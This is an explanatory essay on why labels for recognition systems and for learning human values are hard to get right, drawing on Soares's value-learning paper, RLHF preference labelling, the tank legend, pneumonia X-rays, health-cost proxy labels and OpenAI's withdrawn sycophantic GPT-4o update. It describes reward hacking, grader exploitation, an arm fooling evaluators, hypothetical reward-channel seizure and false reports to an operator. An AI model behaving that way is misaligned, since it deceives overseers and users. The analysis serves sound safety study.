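# Why good training labels are hard to produce, for recognition systems and for learning human values

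## What a label is, and what it would mean to label outcomes

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task from examples that each come with an answer, called a label. A recognition system is a program that has learned in this way to assign new inputs to categories, such as a spam filter or software that looks for tumours in X-rays. Companies that build chatbots use a related method to teach a model which of two replies people prefer. All of these methods depend on good labelled examples, which are often hard to produce, for reasons ranging from careless labelling to real doubt about the right answer.

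Nate Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argued that a machine which learned what to value from labelled data would meet the same difficulty, with mistakes that "could be both dangerous and difficult to notice". Value learning means building a system that learns from data what people value, instead of having programmers write it in by hand. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of very capable AI. MIRI's January 2015 announcement, *New report*, presented the paper as the last of six setting out the institute's research agenda. How far the comparison with recognition holds depends on the details of both, and recognition is the easier place to start.

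### A cat recogniser

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells whether a photograph shows a cat. A handwritten rule such as "pointed ears, whiskers, four legs" would include foxes and miss a cat asleep in a ball. So she collects 10,000 photographs and pays people, the labellers, to mark each one "cat" or "no cat". She sets aside 1,000 at random and trains the program on the other 9,000, the training set.

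The program has very many adjustable settings. For each training photograph, it computes a probability that the picture shows a cat, and the training procedure compares this with the label. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so the penalty is large when the program assigns a high probability to an answer that differs from the label. The procedure shifts the settings slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times.

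A low penalty on the training set proves little, because a program with enough settings can store the 9,000 answers. The developer therefore kept back 1,000 photographs as a held-out test set. If the program's answer differs from the label on 30 of them, its test error is 3%. She uses this as an estimate of how often the program will be wrong on unlabelled photographs.

The estimate holds only if the new photographs resemble the old ones. It also measures how often the program disagrees with the labels, which can differ from how often it is wrong about cats. If the labellers marked every hairless cat "no cat", they did so in the test set too, and a program that has learned their mistake will be scored as correct on those photographs.

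A satisfactory labelled set has to meet four requirements:

- The labels are correct. A picture of a cat carries the label "cat".
- Different labellers would give the same picture the same label. They will for a tabby on a sofa; they may not for a lynx, a plush toy or a tail leaving the frame.
- The label measures the thing intended. A developer who saves money by marking as "cat" every picture that a web search for "cat" returns has recorded the behaviour of a search engine, and her cats will include tins of cat food. A recorded quantity that stands in for the intended one is a proxy label.
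- The examples vary along every dimension that matters, such as breed, posture, light and background. If every cat in the set is indoors, the labels leave it open whether being indoors is part of being a cat.

A set can meet any three of these and fail the fourth. Correct, unanimous labels on exactly the right question don't help with outdoor cats if no photograph in the collection shows one. The held-out test is least able to reveal this failure, because the developer drew the test photographs from the same collection. Soares illustrates the point with an old story about a tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. He then applies it to values, arguing that if the training set neglects an important dimension of value, the test environment will probably neglect it too.

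### From images to outcomes

Soares turns to learning because he thinks writing goals by hand is close to hopeless. In his opening example, programmers tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction does not rule out stealing resources, wrecking the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping test subjects. Each omission is obvious once somebody points it out, but the programmers would have to list them all in advance. Soares also argues that a system clever enough to work out what they meant would not solve the problem, because it could understand their intention without being motivated by it.

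Nobody can write down a formal criterion for a cat in a video stream, but developers can still train a system to recognize cats by showing it examples. Value might be learnable in the same way, even if it is too intricate to define.

The analogy between cat recognition and value learning is hard to extend to the training examples. A cat recogniser classifies images, and an image is a grid of numbers that stays the same whatever the program has learned. A value learner would have to classify outcomes, meaning states of affairs that its actions might bring about. Soares asks what format such a data set would take, and in answer sketches a system that builds a causal model of the world from its observations, uses the model to predict where each available action leads, rates the predicted outcomes, and carries out the action with the best-rated one. The training data would then be described or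 observed states of affairs, each labelled with a rating of how good it is, and each new example would change how the system rates other possible outcomes.

In that sketch a label attaches to something inside the system's model of the world, and the model can change. Soares uses a deliberately simple goal, producing diamond, as an example. The programmers think in terms of atoms, so they label each training outcome by the number of carbon atoms in it that are bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's world model. Later the system arrives at a better physics, based on protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool now finds no carbon, so almost every outcome gets the same rating, and what the system does depends on the small probability it still assigns to a universe with fundamental carbon atoms. The labellers made no mistake, but the things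 their labels referred to are no longer in the model, which cannot happen with a label on a photograph. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem, and he judged in 2015 that it needed new ideas before anyone could formalise a solution.

Soares argues in a footnote that reinforcement learning does not remove the need to describe outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. An operator could send a high reward whenever things went well, without having to describe a good outcome to anyone. But a sufficiently intelligent system trained this way would behave as intended only until it could take decisive control of the channel through which the reward arrives. It could then get a high reward without producing the good outcome. He concludes that the goal has to refer to outcomes in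 the world, and that a reward defined over observations is not enough.

In another of his cases, observations fail as a substitute for outcomes even though nobody seizes any channel. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend what it saves on making the operator's life better. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe. An operator who believes the report will prefer the second course, which brings the same good news and some extra comforts. Abandoning the friend therefore ranks higher when labellers judge what the operator saw, though it would rank lower if they judged what happened. This is a strong argument for labelling outcomes, but it also shows how hard that is, because labellers have only observations to go on.

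*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that inferring values from behavior instead of labels has a limit even if the inference is perfect, because people care about many outcomes towards which they never get to show their attitude. For example, nobody's behavior shows how they would rank two cancer cures that do not exist yet, so we have to ask people about cases like these.

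### Preference labels and reward models

Developers settled on a more modest format than Soares's. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them a score to maximise. They showed a person two video clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The person could pick one, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Contractors were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task, typically spent three to five seconds on a pair, and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task.

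Such a choice between two outputs is a preference label. Christiano and colleagues used the collected choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score any stretch of behaviour. The first program then learned by reinforcement to raise that score. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

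Comparisons carry less information than marks out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found them easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research programme written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, adds that people are generally poor at giving numerical rewards directly. The number often depends on how well the program has recently performed, so the same behaviour earns different marks at different times.

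For language models, labellers compare two replies to the same prompt (the text that a user enters) instead of two clips. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with revisions into 2026) describes forms on which a labeller marks one of five positions, from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Developers have commonly reduced these answers to a plain A or B before training, which discards the strength of preference. The reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts, and Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about a million preference pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other AI models and automatic checks, as well as experts, among the sources of preference labels.

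To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives reply A the score rA and reply B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

Suppose labellers choose A over B 73% of the time. The odds in favour of A are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 0.99, so the formula puts A's score about 1 above B's. A gap of 2 would mean labellers chose A 88% of the time, and a gap of 0 would mean an even split. Differences in chess Elo ratings predict the chance of winning in much the same way. Training uses the same penalty as the cat recogniser, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled answer, which is now "A" or "B". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, points out that this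 is ordinary supervised learning with preferences as the labels.

The formula uses only the gap between scores, so scores of 5 and 4 fit the data as well as scores of −95 and −96, and the comparisons don't show how good a reply must be to be acceptable. Lambert warns that the "chosen" reply is often just the better of the two, and that both may be wrong. The 73% could come from labellers who all lean slightly towards A, or from a population in which 73% firmly want A and the other 27% firmly want B. The score gap is about 1 in both cases.

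As the gap grows, the formula's predicted chance of a contrary answer approaches zero, but people sometimes misclick even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the predicted probability of either answer never exceeds 95%.

Preference labels meet the four requirements less well than the label "cat" does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that they are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical data set are, because two reasonable labellers may disagree and a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The first is a failure of agreement, and in the second the label measures how persuasive a reply sounds. Developers can hold back some comparisons and count how many the reward model predicts, just as with photographs, but a high count shows only that the model agrees with the labellers. Labellers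 also compare clips or pieces of text, and seldom the state of the world that follows from them. In the case of the friend in hiding, a labeller comparing the system's two reports would make the same mistake as the operator.

For some tasks, developers replace the labeller's judgement with a grader, an automatic check whose result serves as the label. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a product the company is now retiring, describes checks that return a number from 0 to 1. One kind tests whether an answer matches a reference string, another measures how similar two texts are, a third runs a piece of code, and a fourth uses a second language model to assign a mark. In one example, the program must extract a name and an email address. The grader averages a lenient score for the name with a strict one for the address, so an answer with the wrong address never gets above 0.5. The technique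 will remain in use after the product is gone, since Lambert counts training on automatically verifiable answers among the three main methods by which developers now refine a language model. Fatigue does not affect a grader, and one whose check is fixed code gives the same answer the same mark every time. But a person still wrote the reference answer and decided to judge answers by whether they match it, so the third requirement applies in full. OpenAI warns that models in training sometimes learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses, which shows up as high marks from the grader and low marks from human experts.

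### The case for expecting it to work

Leike and colleagues' programme rests on the assumption that a system can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Like Soares, they start with the example of telling cats from dogs. The visual difference is fuzzy and nobody can write it down, but machine learning has mastered it given enough labelled data. Understanding what another person wants also involves fuzzy concepts, and most people manage it, so they think it reasonable to expect that a program can learn those concepts too. Some intentions may have no precise definition, in which case learning is the only way to convey them. They also assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it, so labels could train a system to outperform the people who provide them.

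Leike and colleagues do not claim that success is guaranteed, and they leave aside whose preferences the labels should express. They note that even a lookup table would get the reward right with unlimited data of the right kind, so the practical question is whether a system can learn the reward accurately enough within a realistic labelling budget. A system that has already learned notions such as fairness and cooperation from broad experience might need few labels to connect them with what its user wants, but one that generalises in ways foreign to people might need something that no number of labels can supply. They also grant that learned models do badly on inputs unlike their training data, and think this bears on their assumption but does not contradict it.

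Soares would dispute that last step. In his view, a powerful system produces unfamiliar inputs because it searches for plans its programmers never imagined, and a label set that looked complete to them may not cover those plans. Leike and colleagues could answer that labelling can continue after training starts. In their scheme, people keep judging the system's new behaviour as it appears and correct the reward model where it has gone wrong. This works only if people can tell from what they are shown that something has gone wrong.

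## Case reports: the tank story and documented failures

The events in the tank detector story, which Soares calls a "classic parable" of machine learning, probably never took place. In his telling, photographers took pictures of empty woods on one day and of woods with hidden tanks on the next. The program separated the two sets with great accuracy and did very well on photographs that its developers had withheld from training, but it did badly on new photographs. The first day had been sunny and the second cloudy, and the program had learned to measure brightness.

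### Where the tank story came from

Soares cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, whose 1992 article *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* reverses the weather, with the tanks in sunshine. They call the story "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". Connectionism is the study of neural networks, the programs with many adjustable settings that most recognition systems now use. Jeff Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that Hubert Dreyfus retold the story almost word for word in a 1992 book but left out "the legend of". Neither version gives a source.

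Gwern Branwen collected more than twenty retellings for his essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they differ in nearly every detail. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network detects clouds, shadows, trees or a difference in film development instead. Writers who cite a source cite a fairly recent one, such as Dreyfus, and the story can't be traced further back from there.

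The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in a 2013 email that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Afterwards he said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, though he does not claim that anybody checked.

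Branwen suspects that the speakers were Kanal and Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Their 1964 paper reports no such failure, and Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the image, so their program may have been unable to make the mistake. Branwen proposes that somebody in the audience repeated Fredkin's question as if it were a finding, that secrecy kept the researchers from contradicting it, and that Dreyfus eventually put a version into print. This is conjecture, but no first-hand account of the failure has appeared in sixty years, and Branwen seems right that it probably never happened.

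### Does the story overstate the risk?

Branwen wants people to stop telling the story, partly because he thinks it exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely standardise the brightness of training images. They also add lighter, darker, cropped or flipped copies of each picture under the same label, which makes brightness a poor cue. They usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million or more varied photographs, and they can draw heatmaps of the image regions that most affected an answer.

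Even a skewed training set tends to leave a recogniser less accurate but still useful. Branwen cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a car recogniser trained on one set of images fell from 57% accuracy to 36% when tested on another. He adds that a system in continuous use partly corrects itself, because each mistake becomes a new training example. He worries more about systems that learn from a wrong reward, because a better learner pursues the wrong objective more effectively and more data does not help.

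Soares's argument about neglected dimensions does not depend on the tank story, which only illustrates it. He also gives an example about values. Suppose labellers give high ratings to real cases of happy people and low ratings to real cases of suffering. They may not think to include animatronic figures that imitate happiness and label them as worthless. A system trained on these labels could then rate such figures as highly as real people.

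Most of Branwen's remedies deal with cues that developers already know to be irrelevant. Developers can brighten or darken a photograph of a cat because they know it will still show a cat. Nobody has a comparable list of changes that don't affect the value of an outcome. The two risks that Branwen separates are also no longer separate in a value learner, because its goal comes from the labels and skewed labels therefore produce a wrong reward. His point about self-correction does count against Soares, provided that somebody recognises the mistakes.

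### Spurious cues in real data

One training failure with real tanks did happen, but it involved dogs. Branwen describes how the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks in the Second World War, using its own tanks for practice. The dogs then sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because the two sides' tanks used different fuel.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Branwen quotes, says his insect-recognition project made "exactly the same mistake" as the one in the legend. Student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in different patterns on different days. The trained program was surprisingly good, but a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence an answer, showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects to classify the images, which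 could have happened even if every label was correct.

Dietterich's advice is to randomise the order of photography even if you don't know what you are controlling for. This answers Soares better than any list of known cues, because it also breaks the link between the label and things nobody has thought of. It works because the photographer can choose which insect to photograph on which day. Nobody can randomise the features of real outcomes in this way, because they occur together, as happiness does with having a brain.

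A case involving hospital X-rays is much better measured. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. At Mount Sinai, people labelled 405 reports by hand, and a program trained on those labelled the rest. According to these labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

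The researchers scored each network by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the first test. When the researchers tested the network within one hospital system at a time, so that knowing the hospital no longer helped, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

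A second network, trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because the network could identify it from most individual regions of an NIH image.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. The overall pneumonia rate was the same in every group, but the split of cases between the two systems varied. The network trained with a 5% rate in both systems scored 0.739 on held-out images from those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. The network trained with a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH scored 0.899 and 0.641. Balancing the rates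 nearly closed the gap but lowered the held-out score, so a developer who chose between the two networks by that score would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there were positive. The network trained on data from both hospital systems also did at least as well in Indiana as the networks trained on data from only one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. In the original data, the hospital cue therefore seems to have inflated the developers' confidence more than it harmed the network.

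Labelling may have widened the difference between hospitals. The Mount Sinai program marked an X-ray as positive when the radiologist had explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used. But many Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so some of the difference was probably real.

Developers can balance the rates only if they know which groups to balance, and using a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from those taken on the wards without error, and the pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers discovered the inversion only when they looked through the images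 by hand.

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the tube often appears in X-rays labelled "collapsed lung". Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to spot the tube and then miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so testing the network at another hospital might not expose the fault.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

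The insect labels were correct, and the problem came from an extra clue in the photographs that gave away the answer. With a proxy label, a program that learned every recorded answer perfectly would still be wrong.

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. The product's stated goal was to predict patients' health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost.

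Because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients who are equally ill. Cost therefore understates how much care Black patients need, though it seems a sensible label because sicker people generally need more care and the bills are already recorded. In the sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more.

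Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score automatically qualified for consideration in the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor for a decision. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

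Testing the software against held-out costs would not have exposed this bias because, as the trade publication HealthExec explained, accurate predictions of cost contain the same bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had both the software's scores and the same patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. Outside researchers can rarely get such data on a commercial product.

The researchers took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they replaced the label with one that combined predicted cost and the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while HealthExec reports a reduction of 84%. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the case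 as its example of "label bias" and has developers ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

The repair was possible because the records contained a better measure of illness than cost. A developer who suspects that people's approval is a poor proxy for what they value has no comparable measure to switch to.

### When labellers reward the wrong thing

In the pneumonia and health-care cases, a program gave wrong scores. A reward model's mistakes also affect a second program, which developers train to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

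In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI applied the method of Christiano and colleagues to written text. For one set of experiments, contractors read a news article or an online post and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers used 60,000 of these choices to train a version of the language model GPT-2, which became what they called a "smart copier". It typically copied whole sentences from the original, skipping any irrelevant introduction. Labellers preferred its output to human-written reference summaries, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

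Ziegler and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers favoured copied text. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some labellers may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check a summary. In either case, the labellers did roughly what the researchers had asked, and their labels measured something narrower than the quality of a summary.

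Leike and colleagues proposed handling gaps in the labels by continuing to label while the program trains. Ziegler and colleagues tried this, collecting judgements of the program's latest summaries and retraining the reward model 19 times during training. On the online posts, labellers preferred this program's summaries 71% of the time over those of a program trained only on labels for the original model's output. The second program often wrote inaccurate summaries. Fresh labels thus helped with inaccuracy, which labellers were looking for, but they could not be expected to remove copying, because labellers did not object to it.

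The same contractors also judged the finished programs. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because a program could satisfy the contractors even if their judgements didn't capture what the researchers cared about. Disagreement between the two groups gave reason to doubt those judgements. When choosing among four summaries of an online post, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the contractors only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers published samples of the output so that readers could judge for themselves.

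One of the failures Branwen lists comes from Christiano and colleagues' own work. A simulated robot arm was supposed to reach a target, and people judged its attempts from video. The arm learned to stop between the camera and the target, where it looked as if it had arrived. Like the operator whose friend is in hiding, the labellers could judge only what they could see.

Branwen also recounts an accident during Ziegler and colleagues' research. A programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, and a new training run started overnight while the developers slept. The model learned to produce coherent obscenities rather than nonsense, because these now got the highest score. The fault was obvious to anyone who read a line of the output. The labels were no worse than before. Reversing the output of a cat recogniser would only make it useless, but reversing the reward trained the model to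 produce the text that the reward model had learned to rate as bad.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, is a better test of Soares's warning about mistakes that are hard to notice. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

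In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains the model on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI considered these labels useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that they can favour agreeable answers.

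OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Besides adding the thumbs-up feedback, the update changed the handling of memory and newer data, and each of these changes had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI gave no figure for how much each change contributed, so its account supports the claim that approval labels helped to cause the problem, but not that they would have caused it alone.

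OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault. The model did well on the standard test sets, but none of the test sets used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, though it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too, just as held-out photographs from the same box would show the same bubbles. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

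Restoring the old model removed the immediate problem. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good. The second promise matters more for Soares's argument. A sycophancy test covers a fault people now know to look for, but the expert testers had noticed something before there was a test for it.

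### Why a list of cases gives no failure rate

Branwen argues that if skewed data sets were a serious and common problem, people could point to many ruined systems and would not need a fictional story from the 1960s. This argument is weaker than it looks, because projects may contain faults that nobody has had the means to find. Dietterich's team found one with a saliency map, Zech and colleagues with X-rays from a third hospital system, and Obermeyer and colleagues by comparing medical records with a commercial product's scores. But researchers also have more reason to write up a striking failure than an uneventful success, so a long list of failures would not prove that they are common either.

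A good case report can establish that a failure is possible and trace how it happened. The pneumonia study does this especially well because it varied the suspected cause and found that the error grew with it. It also comes closest to showing how often such failures occur, since its networks did significantly worse on outside data in three of five comparisons, but those comparisons cover only one disease and three hospital systems. OpenAI's account covers a single update and doesn't report how many others had a milder version of the same fault.

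## Theory: when the labels fit more than one concept

In Dietterich's insect photographs, the type of insect and the pattern of bubbles changed together, so a program could get every label right by looking at either. The cat recogniser can run into the same trouble. Suppose the developer's whole collection looks like this:

| Photograph | Shows a cat | Taken indoors | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby on a sofa | yes | yes | cat |
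| Siamese in a kitchen | yes | yes | cat |
| Dog in a field | no | no | no cat |
| Empty beach | no | no | no cat |

Four rules fit every row of the table. A program could answer "cat" when the photograph shows a cat, when it was taken indoors, when both are true, or when at least one is true. The rules give different answers only for cats outdoors and rooms without cats, which the table doesn't include. All four therefore get the same penalty in training, and the labels don't favour the one the developer had in mind. This problem is called underdetermination, which means that the labels fit two or more concepts equally well.

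More photographs of the same kinds would not help. Examples with n yes-or-no features come in 2^n possible kinds, and there are 2^(2^n) rules for sorting those kinds into two categories. Labelling m of the kinds leaves 2^(2^n − m) rules that fit. With ten features there are 1,024 kinds, so a developer who had labelled 1,000 of them would still have 2^24, or about 17 million, rules to choose from. Exactly half of those rules would classify any given unlabelled kind as "cat".

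A program that generalizes beyond its labels therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others. The usual bias is towards simple rules, which is sensible in general but doesn't guarantee that the program will find the intended one. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI survey of open problems, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) expect a program to settle on a very simple boundary if one fits the labels, such as brightness in the tank story.

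All four rules score 100% on a held-out test from the same collection. Even if one photograph in 1,000 showed a cat outdoors, a random test set of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing no such photograph. If it contained one, the "indoors" rule would score 99.9%, and few developers would investigate.

### Happiness and its imitations

Soares's example of the animatronic figures has the same structure. The labellers' ratings fit both "people who are happy" and "human-shaped things that look happy". The two usually go together in daily life, so few real cases would fit one and not the other. Soares suspects that people would leave out many other such examples because they seem too obvious to mention.

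The example comes from a real proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he argued that laws like Isaac Asimov's rules for robots could not constrain a very intelligent machine, because laws are ambiguous and the machine might find loopholes. He wanted machines to value human happiness instead. Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards. Hibbard himself warned that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He recommended a mother's love as the model, since she values each of her children.

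Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), objected that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would also satisfy such a recogniser, so the design would appear to work until the machine could make them. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent mind learns to look beyond the cues it starts with. A baby loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later forms a much richer picture of her. He argued that a machine would likewise come to connect happiness with friends, freedom, health and worthwhile work. He added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never wanted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

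The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* points out that he went on to answer yes. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this contradictory, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one, as even simple networks can learn to do. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that the picture counts as a mistake only relative to what the programmers wanted. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the photographs in the tank story, could still sort them by brightness.

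Hibbard was right that a network can learn to separate the two kinds of face, but it needs a label, or some other source of information, to learn that only one of them counts. By then he had also proposed a recogniser that would keep learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. This resembles Leike and colleagues' later plan to continue labelling during training. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between Hibbard's two proposals. He worried that a machine able to mass-produce smiling pictures would soon have so many of them that people's frowns no longer mattered.

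Soares isn't quite right to say in a footnote that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. The note he cites, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), still rejects the smiley-face argument and calls it moot. The error Hibbard admits there is that a machine rewarded for people's satisfaction would alter the people to make them easier to satisfy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes rating outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If today's people judge tomorrow's outcomes, for example, the machine gains nothing by altering tomorrow's people. Today's people would still have to know enough about those outcomes to judge them.

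### Why searching makes the gap worse

A recogniser that has learned "indoors" instead of "cat" goes wrong only when somebody gives it an outdoor cat or an empty room. A system that picks the plan with the highest predicted rating is much more likely to encounter cases its labels don't cover. Suppose one plan in a million gets an extremely high rating by mistake. A program that rates plans as people propose them would encounter about one such plan in every million proposals. A program that searches ten million plans would find about ten and choose one of them, because they have the highest ratings.

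Soares describes the problem with three measurements: how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how large they are on average, and how much they matter morally. Almost all human experience covers a small range of these measurements, in which the objects are people about two metres tall who matter a great deal. If labels come only from that range, they contain little information about size or moral worth, because neither varies much. Suppose the system learns to value only the count. A two-centimetre figure needs a millionth of the material of a two-metre figure with the same proportions, so the system would get the highest count from tiny objects with little or no moral worth.

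He supports this with a comparison to linear programming, the mathematics of maximising a weighted sum within straight-line limits, where a best solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system will often push variables missing from its objective to extreme values. The theorem covers only linear problems, and Soares offers the general claim as an intuition. A missing variable goes to an extreme when changing it frees resources for something in the objective. Size is one such variable, because smaller figures take fewer resources to make, but the colour of the figures' hats might stay as it was.

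Even weak search programs find solutions that their makers overlooked. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to develop an oscillating circuit on real hardware. It used the circuit board's printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation containing every feature that people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator.

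Soares argues that forbidding bad plans one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the system is still maximising the same quantity and moves to the nearest route that nobody has forbidden. If developers require real humans to stop it from building imitations, it might drug the humans, and if they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Additional labels have the same weakness if each one covers only the case that prompted it. More labels help more if the learner draws a general lesson from them, which again depends on its inductive bias.

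Another response is to make the system search less hard. Taylor and colleagues list "mild optimization" among their research topics, meaning the design of systems that stop once they have achieved a goal reasonably well. Such a system would be less likely to reach a badly labelled extreme, but the labels would still be as ambiguous as before.

### A learner that asks

A developer who knows that the training data lacks outdoor cats can photograph some. Soares therefore wants a learner that detects where its labels give little information and asks its operators about those cases. He calls this ambiguity identification.

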